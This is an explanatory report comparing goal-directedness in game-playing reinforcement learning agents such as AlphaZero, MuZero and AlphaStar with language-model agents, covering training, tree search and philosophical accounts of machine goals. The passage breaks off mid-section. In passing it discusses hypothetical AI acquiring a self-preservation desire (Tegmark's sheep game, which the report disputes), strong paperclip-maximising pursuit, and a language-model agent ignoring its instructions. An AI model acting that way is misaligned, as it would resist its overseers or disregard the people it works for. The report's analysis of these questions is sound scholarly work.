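# Goal-directedness in game-playing reinforcement learning agents and language-model agents

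## The two kinds of system

In artificial intelligence, an agent in the loosest sense is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Goal-directedness is the degree to which an agent organises its behaviour around bringing about some outcome. Game agents and language-model agents differ sharply in where that outcome could come from. Engineers train a game agent to play one game or a fixed set of games by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A language-model agent is a neural network that produces text, running inside ordinary software that turns the text into actions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes language-model agents as a new class that arrived after decades of work on reinforcement learning agents, whose best-known successes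 came in games.

This report refers repeatedly to three game agents. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which matched AlphaZero at those three games without access to the rules and also learned 57 Atari video games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) presented AlphaStar, which plays a real-time war game with hidden information and reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. The recurring example of a language-model agent is Claude, a family of models from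 Anthropic. Its 2024 version, Claude 3.5, could already view screenshots, move a cursor and click, and its successors run as agents in broadly the same way.

The common distinction between game agents built to win and language models built to imitate people is too neat. AlphaStar began by imitating human players and does not search through possible futures while it plays, and developers now train language models on reward as well as on text. We need some vocabulary to judge how much this matters to which kind of system is more goal-directed, and in what sense.

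### Reinforcement learning in one board game

Tic-tac-toe is enough to illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) applies these terms to board games: a position is a state, a move is an action, the score at the end is the reward, and a player's strategy is its policy.

A state has to contain everything that affects what can happen next. In tic-tac-toe, the marks on the board are enough. A chess state needs more than the positions of the pieces, because the right to castle and the rule on repeated positions depend on earlier moves. Silver and colleagues therefore also gave AlphaZero's network the castling rights, a repetition count and a count of moves without progress.

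The reward is a number that the environment returns after an action. For a board game the usual choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with 0 for every move before the end. The return is the total reward from some moment onwards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Plaat sets it to 1 for chess and Go, where a win on move 80 is worth as much as a win on move 20. With γ = 1 and no reward until the end, the return is the result of the game.

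A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Suppose X holds the top-left and top-middle squares, O holds the middle-left and centre squares, and it is X's turn. X's policy might play top-right with probability 0.9, which wins at once, and bottom-left with probability 0.1, after which a competent O completes the middle row. The value of the position is the return that X can expect from it:

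0.9 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

A better policy would raise that value to 1 on the same board, so a value depends on both the state and the policy. A value function estimates this value for every state. Another version, usually written Q(s, a), estimates the value of each move in a state, here +1 for top-right and −1 for bottom-left.

How does a learner get these numbers? Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a computer to start from the finished boards and work backwards, giving each earlier position the best result that the player to move can force. Chess is far too big for that, so the program has to estimate values from play. One standard rule, temporal-difference learning, nudges the value of a position towards the value of the position that followed it:

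V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the position that the player faces on its next turn and α is a small step size. If V(s) is 0.2, V(s′) is 0.6, the reward in between is 0 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.24. Over many games the effect of a win at the end spreads back to the early moves that made it likely, even though those moves earned no reward themselves. The learner also has to try moves that look inferior now and then, or it may never find out that they are good.

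A table of values for a large game would not fit in any memory, so a neural network replaces it. The network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that maps a position to a value, to move probabilities, or to both. It has far fewer parameters than there are positions, so it must generalise, which lets it handle positions that never came up in training.

Some game-playing agents learn through self-play, in which the same network makes the moves for both sides, so the agent's opponent gets stronger as the agent does. AlphaZero's chess version started from random parameters and trained on 44 million self-play games in nine hours.

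Plaat, like most textbook authors, writes that the agent's goal is to learn how to maximise reward. It is safer to read this as describing the training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers by adjusting the network. Once a chess network has stopped learning, reward no longer changes it. The definition of the training set-up doesn't establish whether the finished network pursues winning, reward, or anything at all.

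### Closed environments

Every game above is a closed environment. The rules and the set of legal moves are fixed, anyone can restart the game, and it has a clear end with a score.

AlphaZero depends on perfect knowledge of the rules, which Silver and colleagues supplied. It used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. In chess, the network's output covers 4,672 encoded moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest. Chess and shogi games that exceeded a maximum length counted as draws. Such an agent can affect the world only by moving pieces, so it can't cheat, distract its opponent or refuse to play.

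A closed environment can still be large and complex. In StarCraft II, a player has roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step and sees only what its own units can see. But a player loses when all its buildings are gone, the interface accepts a fixed set of commands, and Vinyals and colleagues could run 16,000 matches at once for each agent in training.

A language-model agent with access to a command line and the web has few of these guarantees, and some of its actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) point out that tasks for such agents usually lack a single correct answer. They list unexpected changes, long time horizons and multiple stakeholders among the things that make an environment complex.

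But closure is a property of the environment, and a language model can work in a closed one too. A programming contest with automatic tests resembles a board game in that a program either passes or fails, and another attempt takes only computing time. Kapoor and colleagues cite figures for AlphaCode, a system for such contests, whose accuracy rose from near zero on a first attempt to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Much of this persistence comes from retries without penalty and a reliable check, though it looks a lot like striving towards an outcome. Comparing a game agent in its game with a language-model agent on the open web therefore also involves comparing their environments.

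### How developers make a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training starts from random parameters and a vast body of mostly human writing. At each point in the text, the training program looks at the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss:

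loss = −ln p

If the next word after "the king moves one" is "square" and the model gives it a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.22. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

This is imitation learning, the training of a system to reproduce recorded behaviour. The loss has no term for outcomes in the world, so continuing a beginner's game with blunders lowers it just as well as continuing a grandmaster's game with strong moves.

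Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training. They usually begin with fine-tuning, which is the same kind of prediction on a much smaller set of examples of what they want, such as instructions paired with good replies. Reinforcement learning usually follows, and the terms from the tic-tac-toe example still apply. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, the policy is the model itself, and the reward is typically one number at the end of a reply. In one version, people compare pairs of replies, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its prediction serves as the reward. In another, a program checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or running tests on code. The big difference from a board-game learner is that a language model starts this stage with a policy that already produces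 fluent and often competent text.

### From model to agent

The prompt is the text the model receives before it begins to write. The context is everything the model can draw on at a given moment: the prompt, whatever it has written since, and whatever the surrounding software has added. A tool is a program, such as a web search or a command line, that the model can call by writing a request in an agreed format. The scaffold, or harness, is the ordinary software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and a stopping rule.

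Suppose a programmer asks a language-model agent to repair a failing test. The scaffold puts the request into the context with a description of the tools. It then runs each command the model writes and adds the output to the context until a stopping rule applies. The rule can be as simple as a spending limit. The developers of SWE-Agent, an agent for software work, capped each run at four dollars, which Kapoor and colleagues translate into hundreds of thousands of tokens.

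The repaired test is a prompt-supplied goal, a goal stated in the text that the model gets at run time. Change the sentence, and the same model with the same parameters works towards something else. AlphaZero has no such input. To have it lose at chess on purpose, engineers would need to retrain it or rewrite part of its search. AlphaStar is a partial exception, because its network can take in a summary of a human player's strategy, such as the order in which to construct buildings, and part of its training rewarded it for following that summary. (In its rated matches against people it played without one.)

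Which kind of system counts as more of an agent depends largely on the definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven from computer science. One, from 1995, requires only perception and action, and Kapoor and colleagues note that a thermostat would qualify. A 1999 definition has agents acting to meet their "design objectives", which fits AlphaZero very well. Another, from 1997, requires a system to act "in pursuit of its own agenda", and it's much less obvious that either kind does that. Kapoor and colleagues treat being agentic as a matter of degree. They find that, in existing accounts, systems are more agentic if they take instructions in natural language, use tools, or let the language model decide what the program does next. A chess program is barely agentic by those criteria. But the same accounts also include pursuing a complex goal without instructions on how to reach it, and AlphaZero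 has a strong claim to meeting that criterion.

### Where the contrast breaks down

Before AlphaStar played any game for reward, Vinyals and colleagues trained its network to predict what human players did next, using 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22%. The method is next-word prediction with game commands in place of words. They followed it with a round of fine-tuning on 16,000 games, all of them wins by very highly rated players. The resulting agent ranked above 84% of human players, although nobody had yet rewarded it for winning. (The last batch of data contained only winners, so some information about winning did get in through the selection.)

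Reinforcement learning took AlphaStar from there to 99.8%, and this stage of training still relied on human data. Besides receiving +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the agent was penalized whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy, and some of the time it earned extra reward for following a human strategy. In a simplified experiment on one map, agents that made full use of human data reached a rating of 1,540, while agents trained without any reached 149, well below the 418 of the game's own "Very Easy" computer opponent. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also began by learning from human games. AlphaZero learned from only the rules and self-play, but this is less typical of game agents than many people think.

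AlphaStar also lacks tree search, the feature that makes AlphaZero look most like a planner. AlphaZero and MuZero use tree search to help choose moves, exploring sequences of possible actions and their consequences before acting. AlphaStar takes each action directly from its network, and it doesn't need its value function after training.

| System | Imitates human records first | Trains on reward | Tree search while acting | Accepts a goal in words |
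|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No | Yes | Yes, using the exact rules | No |
| MuZero | No | Yes | Yes, using a learned model | No |
| AlphaStar | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Typical language-model agent | Yes | Yes, in post-training | Usually not | Yes |

Language models have also become more like game agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite 2022 work in which a model got better at reasoning through fine-tuning on its own successful chains of reasoning, and they place such reasoning at the centre of many later advances. When developers train a model on whether its code passes tests, they reward it for results, as they would a game agent, but in a much wider range of situations and starting from a very different policy. AlphaStar's order of training is closer to a language-model agent's than to AlphaZero's. The clearest remaining difference between the two kinds, shown in the last column of the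 table, is that a user can give a language-model agent a new goal by typing a sentence.

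## What it can mean for a machine to have a goal

People use the word "goal" both for the sentence that a user types to a language-model agent and for the win that AlphaZero plays towards. These are different kinds of thing. At least four senses of the word turn up in arguments about machines:

- A training objective is what training pushes up or down, such as a language model's prediction loss.
- An evaluated outcome is a possible result that the system represents and scores while it is choosing, so that a different score could lead to a different choice.
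- An input goal is a description of some desired result in the input that the system receives. The prompt-supplied goal of a language-model agent is the most familiar kind.
- An attributed goal is one that an observer ascribes to the system because doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

A machine can have a goal in one of these senses without having one in the others. A hand-written chess program that scores possible positions evaluates outcomes but has no training objective. A language-model agent that ignores its instructions has an input goal that doesn't affect its behavior.

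It's easy to confuse the objective a system was trained on with a goal that shows in its behaviour. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook defines goal-directedness as behaving in a way that reliably produces particular states of affairs in varied contexts. Finding out whether a system does that requires looking at its behaviour. Yet Crook rates a video recommender highly on goal-directedness because its developers trained it to maximise watch time, which Crook says tailored all its actions to that objective. That may well be true of a good recommender, but a network that has barely begun training has the same objective and does little to raise watch time.

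### The intentional stance

The best-known account of attributed goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player would use the laws of physics to work out how the machine's electrical state will change, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks down. From the intentional stance, the player would assume that the computer is a rational opponent that aims at checkmate and at winning pieces and has information about the position, and would predict that it will make the best move given those goals and that information. The best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance,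 and Dennett thought the intentional stance was a human opponent's best hope of predicting their moves.

The method often fails to pick out a single move, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen that have some merit (Dennett, 1981, *True Believers*). It also goes wrong when the program has a weakness that the player doesn't know about.

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to chess computers works as a way to predict their behaviour, not that the computers really have them. In 1981 he made the stronger claim that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. He does not think this gives a lectern goals, even though we could predict that it will stay put by supposing that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. His reason is that we already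 knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the desire to fit, so the attribution gave us no new power to predict.

People are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. Defining goals by this stance still seems to make them depend on the observer's ignorance, because a good engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning desires, and Martians with perfect physics could predict people in the same way. Dennett accepts that they could, but argues that they would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and sounds, all with much the same effect on the market. In a purely physical description, these are unrelated events.

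*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a related condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food is worthwhile because it unites them. A practical test for machines is therefore whether the supposed goal unites behaviours that otherwise have little in common.

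The stance also requires some idea of which goal to attribute. In chess, the rules specify the goal. For people, Dennett starts from a familiar list that includes survival, food and comfort, and adds that language allows for far more specific desires, such as for a two-egg mushroom omelette. A language-model agent has no obvious list of basic needs, so most attributions of goals to it rest on the words in its prompt or output. Dennett thinks words are excellent evidence of what people want, partly because someone who declares a desire acquires an interest in satisfying exactly that desire. We can't assume that this also holds for a language model.

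### Goal-directed and habitual control

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* builds on Dennett's approach. In Dung's minimal sense, a system is goal-directed if it aims for certain states of itself or its environment in many kinds of situation and seeks to maintain them when disturbed. Dung reads "aims for" as Dennett would, so the definition requires no particular inner state. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid noxious stimuli, but a table doesn't.

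The stronger sense concerns how a system chooses. In goal-directed control, the system represents the value of outcomes separately from its knowledge of which actions lead to them. It combines the two to get the expected value of each action a:

EV(a) = Σ P(o|a) × V(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o|a) is the probability that a leads to o, and V(o) is the value of o. The system takes the action with the highest sum. In habitual control, the system has learned a value for each action in each situation and chooses by those values, without representing the outcomes.

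In the earlier tic-tac-toe position, X can win at once by playing top-right. A goal-directed player works out that top-right makes three in a row and that three in a row is worth +1. A habitual player has learned the number +1 for top-right in this position, so it makes the same move. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the goal-directed player will avoid top-right as soon as it changes the value of three in a row from +1 to −1. The habitual player has to lose some games first. If each loss moves the learned value by the rule Q ← Q + α(r − Q), with r = −1 and α = 0.1, it takes seven losses before the value of top-right falls below 0, the value of a draw.

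According to Dung, behaviour is directly sensitive to the value of possible states of the world only in goal-directed control. These states are evaluated outcomes in the sense defined here. AlphaZero's search fits the description well, because it works out the positions that moves lead to and scores them. AlphaStar is closer to habitual control, since its actions come directly from the network. But it wins from a huge variety of situations against opponents who are trying to stop it, which is strong evidence of goal-directedness in the minimal sense. The lack of a search program doesn't quite rule out goal-directed control, because a large network could in principle learn to compare outcomes internally.

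### Capability, autonomy and complexity

A beginner at chess can want to win as much as a grandmaster does. Goal-directedness is therefore different from capability, though Crook's definition partly merges them, because a player who always loses doesn't reliably bring about wins. A more informative test is to block the player's usual route to a win, or change what counts as winning, and see whether the play adapts. A very weak player may still be hard to tell from one that isn't trying. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2019) similarly distinguishes intelligence from the range of an agent's aims. AlphaZero is better than any human at its one aim, while a cat has wide-ranging aims but no superhuman ability to achieve them.

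Autonomy is also different from goal-directedness. Dung observes that ChatGPT starts acting only when someone sends it a prompt, while the AI in a video game keeps acting by itself. Crook's recommender gets a high score for goal-directedness but only a low to moderate one for autonomy, since it too waits for a user. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that humans still set most of the goals of AI agents, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. This makes the agents less independent but not necessarily less goal-directed, just as a taxi driver whose passenger chooses the destination will still find a way round a closed road.

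A complicated goal isn't necessarily pursued strongly, either. The customer who gives the very detailed omelette order might readily accept soup instead. "Maximise the number of paper clips" is a very short instruction, but a system that pursued it strongly could find it relevant in almost any situation.

### Five test cases

A pocket calculator has no training objective and doesn't weigh outcomes. Its input specifies a sum, but this is an input goal only in the weak sense that any command is. Dung denies that the calculator has a goal even in the minimal sense, because it doesn't continuously seek out or maintain any state. If someone presses the wrong key, it computes the right answer to the wrong sum and doesn't correct the mistake. Saying that it wants correct answers tells us nothing more than that it does arithmetic.

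A thermostat is a harder case. Its dial counts as an input goal, so having a goal in this sense doesn't require language or much sophistication. The thermostat also counteracts disturbances, such as an open window. But Jebari and Lundborg argue that it has no desire about the room's temperature, only a desire to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer passes a threshold. If the sun shines on the thermometer, the thermostat will cool a room that is already cool enough, and it will never close the blinds. Dennett is willing to attribute beliefs and desires to it but thinks they have very little content, since the same mechanism attached to a water tank would control the water level instead. To make its states really about heat, he would give it several ways to learn the temperature, including seeing occupants shiver and knowing enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in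 December, and more ways to act on it, such as buying fuel. An ordinary thermostat has one response to one kind of signal, so it maintains a state under perturbation, but hardly in "many kinds of situation".

Whether a cleaning robot has the goal of a clean floor depends on its design. Jebari and Lundborg suggest that a Roomba's desires amount to something like turning through a random angle after bumping into an object. This behavior gets floors clean, but someone who attributes the goal of a clean floor to the robot will make false predictions, for instance that it will look for a way out when it gets stuck. Chai and Railton describe a more advanced vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room, starts up periodically to check the dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. They count it as an agent with a low profile. The state of the floor affects what this robot does, so there is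 more reason to attribute the goal of a clean floor to it.

A chess engine evaluates outcomes if it scores the positions its moves lead to. There is also a strong case for attributing a goal to it. Dung notes that a subgoal such as capturing the opponent's queen sometimes helps to explain its play, and if an opponent blocks one attack, the engine finds another. A single search program produces all these moves, but a full description of that program still includes the goal, because it scores positions by how good they are for winning. This holds whether the engine learned its behaviour or a programmer wrote it, although Dung, following the philosopher Butlin, counts sensitivity to instrumental value as agency only where the system has learned it.

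The last case is a bare text predictor, a language model with neither post-training nor a scaffold. Dung holds that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex one is to attribute to it the goal of accurate text prediction. This fits the model's behaviour up to a point, such as when it continues a beginner's game with blunders. But a system that valued accurate prediction as an outcome might also steer towards text that is easy to predict, such as one word repeated endlessly. Prediction training gives it no reason to do this, because the next word comes from the training text whatever the model predicts. When the model writes something new, there is no existing text to match. Accurate prediction looks more like the standard by which training shaped each output than a state that the model brings about and protects, so the attribution is doubtful on Dung's own minimal definition.

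The goal of predicting text also differs from the user's goal. Someone who pastes in a chess position usually wants a strong move, and someone who asks a medical question wants a true answer. A model can predict text well and supply neither, because the most likely continuation may be a blunder or a popular mistake. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance explains language models better than the other two stances do. It contrasts these models with hammers and ordinary computer programs, with which nobody holds a human-like conversation. This is a reasonable case for ascribing goals of some kind to language models, but it leaves open whether the useful goals to ascribe are the model's own or those of a person who might have written the text.

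### Could AlphaZero acquire broader goals?

Jebari and Lundborg go on to argue that AlphaZero could never become a general agent, one that can act in many kinds of situation, by improving itself. Their target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that agent-like behaviour might emerge spontaneously in a powerful AI system. (They set aside the different scenario in which developers unwittingly build a general agent from the start.)

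Jebari and Lundborg assume that action needs both beliefs, which resemble a map, and desires, which resemble destinations. To desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A desire is productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive, because when the rabbit finds salad it forms a new desire to eat it. AlphaZero's desire to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position is unproductive, because it leads only to further desires about the board, such as moving a pawn from d2 to d3. They argue that if AlphaZero had the broader desire to win chess matches, and the right beliefs, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

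The crucial step in the argument is that new desires must come from existing ones or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. This is because looking out of the window can correct a belief about rain, but the world can't correct a desire in the same way. Since unproductive desires can't produce productive ones, AlphaZero will never come to want paper clips, however good it gets at chess.

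Jebari and Lundborg apply the same reasoning to a game described by the physicist Max Tegmark, in which a computer earns points when its character saves sheep and a wolf can kill the character. Tegmark says the computer acquires a desire for self-preservation. Jebari and Lundborg reply that it has only learned a sequence of moves that scores well, and that it would not avoid other predators. Their claim about other predators is a prediction about generalisation, and whether it holds depends on the training. A network that had met many kinds of predator might well avoid a new one.

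The main weakness of the argument is that training can also give a system a desire. A StarCraft network with random parameters isn't trying to win, but after enough training on wins and losses, it can play as though it were. The training program produced this desire by changing the network's parameters, without relying on any earlier desire in the network. If every desire had to come from an earlier one, it would be hard to explain how a system got its first.

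Jebari and Lundborg could answer that the training program is an outside influence, which they allow. But then the conclusion depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. Training is external if the agent is only the network, but internal if the agent also includes the program that updates it. The 2020 journal version of *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* identifies the internal process as self-improvement, and AlphaZero's self-play is a fairly natural example of that.

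The premise that unproductive desires can't give rise to productive ones is also close to true by definition. A desire typically counts as productive because of the new desires it can produce, so one that gave rise to a productive desire would already count as productive. In practice, AlphaZero is confined because it trains only on board games and can output only moves. This is a good reason to expect it to remain a game player, but not to expect the same of a network that trains in a richer environment.

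Part of the dispute is about how to use the word "desire". Jebari and Lundborg count a thermostat's rule for switching on the air conditioning as a desire, though an unproductive one. But saying that a device desires to follow its instructions adds nothing to a description of those instructions, and by that standard Dennett's lectern would have desires too. Productivity is still a useful measure of how widely a goal applies. A language-model agent that does more or less whatever its user asks would have a very productive desire, if it has a desire at all.

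Whether the systems compared here have goals depends on which of the four senses is used. The entries below for evaluated outcomes cover only what engineers built in or what appears in the text a model writes.

| Sense | AlphaZero | AlphaStar | Bare language model | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Based on the results of self-play games | Match human play, then win, with extra terms that keep it close to human play | Predict the next token of recorded text | Predict text, then earn reward in post-training |
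| Evaluated outcome | Yes, in its search | None built in | None built in | Sometimes, when it compares options in writing; the comparison may not determine the action |
| Input goal | None | Optional summary of a strategy, absent in its rated matches | The text may mention a goal, but the model's training is only to continue the text | Yes, the user's request |
| Attributed goal | Win the game; predicts play very well | Win the match; predicts play well | Accurate prediction, on Dung's view; doubtful as a state that it maintains | Complete the task; how well this predicts behaviour varies |

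## How game agents choose their moves

AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network that evaluates positions with a search program that selects which positions to evaluate. MuZero uses a similar search but learns a model to use in place of the game's rules. AlphaStar does not use search. These differences affect where the goal is located in each system, and they are central to a philosophical dispute over whether such systems act for reasons.

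### AlphaZero's search

The network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and a number, v, which estimates the result of the game from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for every game but trained a separate network for each. Plaat notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

The search builds a tree of positions that could follow the current one, in rounds called simulations. AlphaZero inherited it from AlphaGo Zero, the program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, had taught to play Go. For each move a from each position s in the tree, the program stores three numbers. P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave the move, N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have passed through it, and Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that those simulations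 reached. Each simulation has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each point until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. **Expansion.** It adds that position to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** The network supplies move probabilities and a value for the new position. If the game has ended there, the program uses the actual result as the value.
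4. **Backup.** The program carries the value back along the path, adding 1 to N and updating Q for every move on it. The sign of the value flips at each level, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

The score in the selection step is

score(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

where the total counts visits to all the moves from s. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network likes but the search has neglected, and c sets its size. Schrittwieser and colleagues, who kept AlphaZero's constants for board games, give c as 1.25 plus a term that grows very slowly with the number of visits. After 800 visits c is still below 1.3.

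Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 99 visits to three moves:

| Move | Q | N | P | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.147 | 0.247 |
| B | 0.25 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.144 | 0.394 |
| C | 0.00 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.149 | 0.149 |

The next simulation follows B, even though the network initially gave A twice the probability and A has been visited twice as often. If this simulation finds a strong reply and returns a value of −0.68, B's average falls to (30 × 0.25 − 0.68)/31 = 0.22. B would still have the highest score, but a few more results like that would send the search back to A. The search could also choose C later, because C's bonus grows with every simulation that follows another move.

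AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training. In matches, it played the move its search had visited most. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average value (Q), because a rarely visited move can have a high average by luck, while the search keeps returning to a move only if its value stays high.

Older chess programs score a move by assuming the best play from both sides, so one badly misjudged position can determine the score. AlphaZero instead averages its neural network's evaluations of the positions it searches after the move, and Silver and colleagues suggest that the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large tree. The average still approaches the value under best play, because the search visits strong replies more and more often.

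*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) illustrates the process with a position from one of AlphaZero's games against the chess program Stockfish. AlphaZero searched through what might follow from pushing a pawn to c6 or to d5, and eventually chose d5 based on what it found.

### How the search trains the network

Each finished self-play game supplies two training targets for every position in it. One is the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. The other is π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The training program adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

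l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log **p** + λ‖θ‖²

where **p** is the list of the network's move probabilities. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's visits. The third, weighted by a small constant λ, discourages large parameters.

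If the completed search gave the same three moves 25%, 70% and 5% of its visits, the network's original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would make the second term about 1.09. The term would fall to its minimum of about 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's shares exactly. Training therefore moves probability from A to B. The next search starts from better guesses, so it can look further along the promising lines, and its visit shares become a better training target.

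AlphaZero's training loss does not directly reward the network for winning. The first term measures how well the network predicts the outcome of a game, so a network that correctly predicted all its own defeats would do very well on it. The second term trains the network to imitate the program's own search, much as another system might imitate a human expert. The pressure to win comes from the search's selection rule, which gives more simulations to moves with higher estimated values. The network then learns to copy the resulting distribution of simulations. So even in AlphaZero, which seems the purest case of a system trained to win, the network's training objective differs from the goal visible in the program's play.

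Using this method, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in a 2017 match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, with one minute per move. The 2018 paper reports a 1,000-game match with three hours per player and 15 extra seconds per move, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi champion Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero at Go.

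AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. It still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Playing strength therefore depends heavily on which positions a program examines, not just on how many.

### What would make AlphaZero play to lose?

One way to find AlphaZero's goal is to ask what an engineer would have to change to reverse it. The engineer could try several changes, which don't all have the same effect.

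The smallest change would be to swap the scores that the search gives to wins and losses when it reaches the end of a game. This would have almost no effect in the opening, because few simulations reach the end of a game and the network would still give high values to positions that are good for winning. The program might play excellent chess for forty moves and then avoid giving checkmate once the search can reach it.

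A more thorough change would reverse the sign of every value in the search, including the network's estimates. In the example, the averages for A, B and C become −0.10, −0.25 and 0. The scores are then 0.047, −0.106 and 0.149, so the search picks C next. The network, with its parameters unchanged, would now help to find bad moves. It would do so clumsily, because its move probabilities would still steer the search toward good moves and its values come from games in which both sides played to win. If the change applies to both sides, the search will also assume that the opponent is trying to lose.

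An engineer who wanted a program to be good at losing would swap wins and losses in the training results and retrain it from scratch. The learned values would then favor positions that tend to lead to a loss, and the search would shift the move probabilities toward moves that reach those positions.

AlphaZero's goal comes from the rule that scores finished games, but training also builds that goal into the network. This complicates the distinction between goal-directed and habitual control. AlphaZero keeps its knowledge of what moves lead to (the rules) separate from its values, as goal-directed control requires. However, the rules assign values only to finished games. At the edge of the search tree, AlphaZero usually relies on the network's learned estimate of a position's value, which will be out of date if the goal changes. AlphaZero is therefore fully goal-directed only where its search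 reaches the end of the game.

### MuZero's learned model

MuZero searches using three learned functions instead of the game's rules. These functions operate on a hidden state, a list of numbers inside the network that represents the position.

| Function | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Recent board positions or screen images | A starting hidden state |
| Dynamics | A hidden state and a proposed action | The next hidden state and the immediate reward |
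| Prediction | A hidden state | Action probabilities and a value |

To consider a move, MuZero first uses its representation function to turn the current situation into a hidden state. Its dynamics function then takes that state and the move and produces a new hidden state, to which MuZero applies its prediction function. MuZero looks further ahead by repeating the dynamics and prediction steps. Its search selects and expands nodes and backs up values much as AlphaZero's does.

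In training, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game and runs the model forward for five steps, using the actions that were actually played. At each step, the training program compares three predictions with what happened:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + λ‖θ‖²

The reward function learns to match the reward the game gave, and the policy learns to match each move's share of the search's visits, as in AlphaZero. In board games, the value function learns to match the final result. In Atari, its target is the score over the next several steps plus an estimate of what comes after, with a discount of 0.997 per step, so a point scored about 230 steps later counts for half as much as an immediate one. All three functions learn together from this one loss.

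MuZero's training loss doesn't require the hidden state to resemble the real board or screen, so the model can drop details that never affect rewards, values or good moves. It may therefore omit most of what a person would call the rules, as long as its predictions of those three things are accurate. The model can also make errors that AlphaZero avoids by using the exact rules. MuZero checks which moves are legal only in the actual position, so its search could in principle follow an illegal move further ahead, though in practice the network quickly learns not to suggest moves that never occur.

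MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game, such as checkmate, where the network should keep predicting the same result. The search therefore contains no official scores that an engineer could swap to make MuZero lose. The goal exists only in learned predictions of value and reward, so the engineer would have to reverse those predictions or retrain the system.

MuZero did slightly better than AlphaZero at Go, with less computation for each position. Across 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041% of the human level, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier system, which had no model. It beat R2D2 in 42 of the games and trained for 12 hours instead of five days. (How much of MuZero's strength comes from searching at the moment of choice is a separate matter.)

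### AlphaStar's training league

AlphaStar chooses each action in a single pass through its network. The network receives the visible units and a memory of the game so far, and outputs an action, the units to carry it out, a target, and when to take in the next observation. AlphaStar therefore has to learn in training what AlphaZero can partly work out by searching ahead during play.

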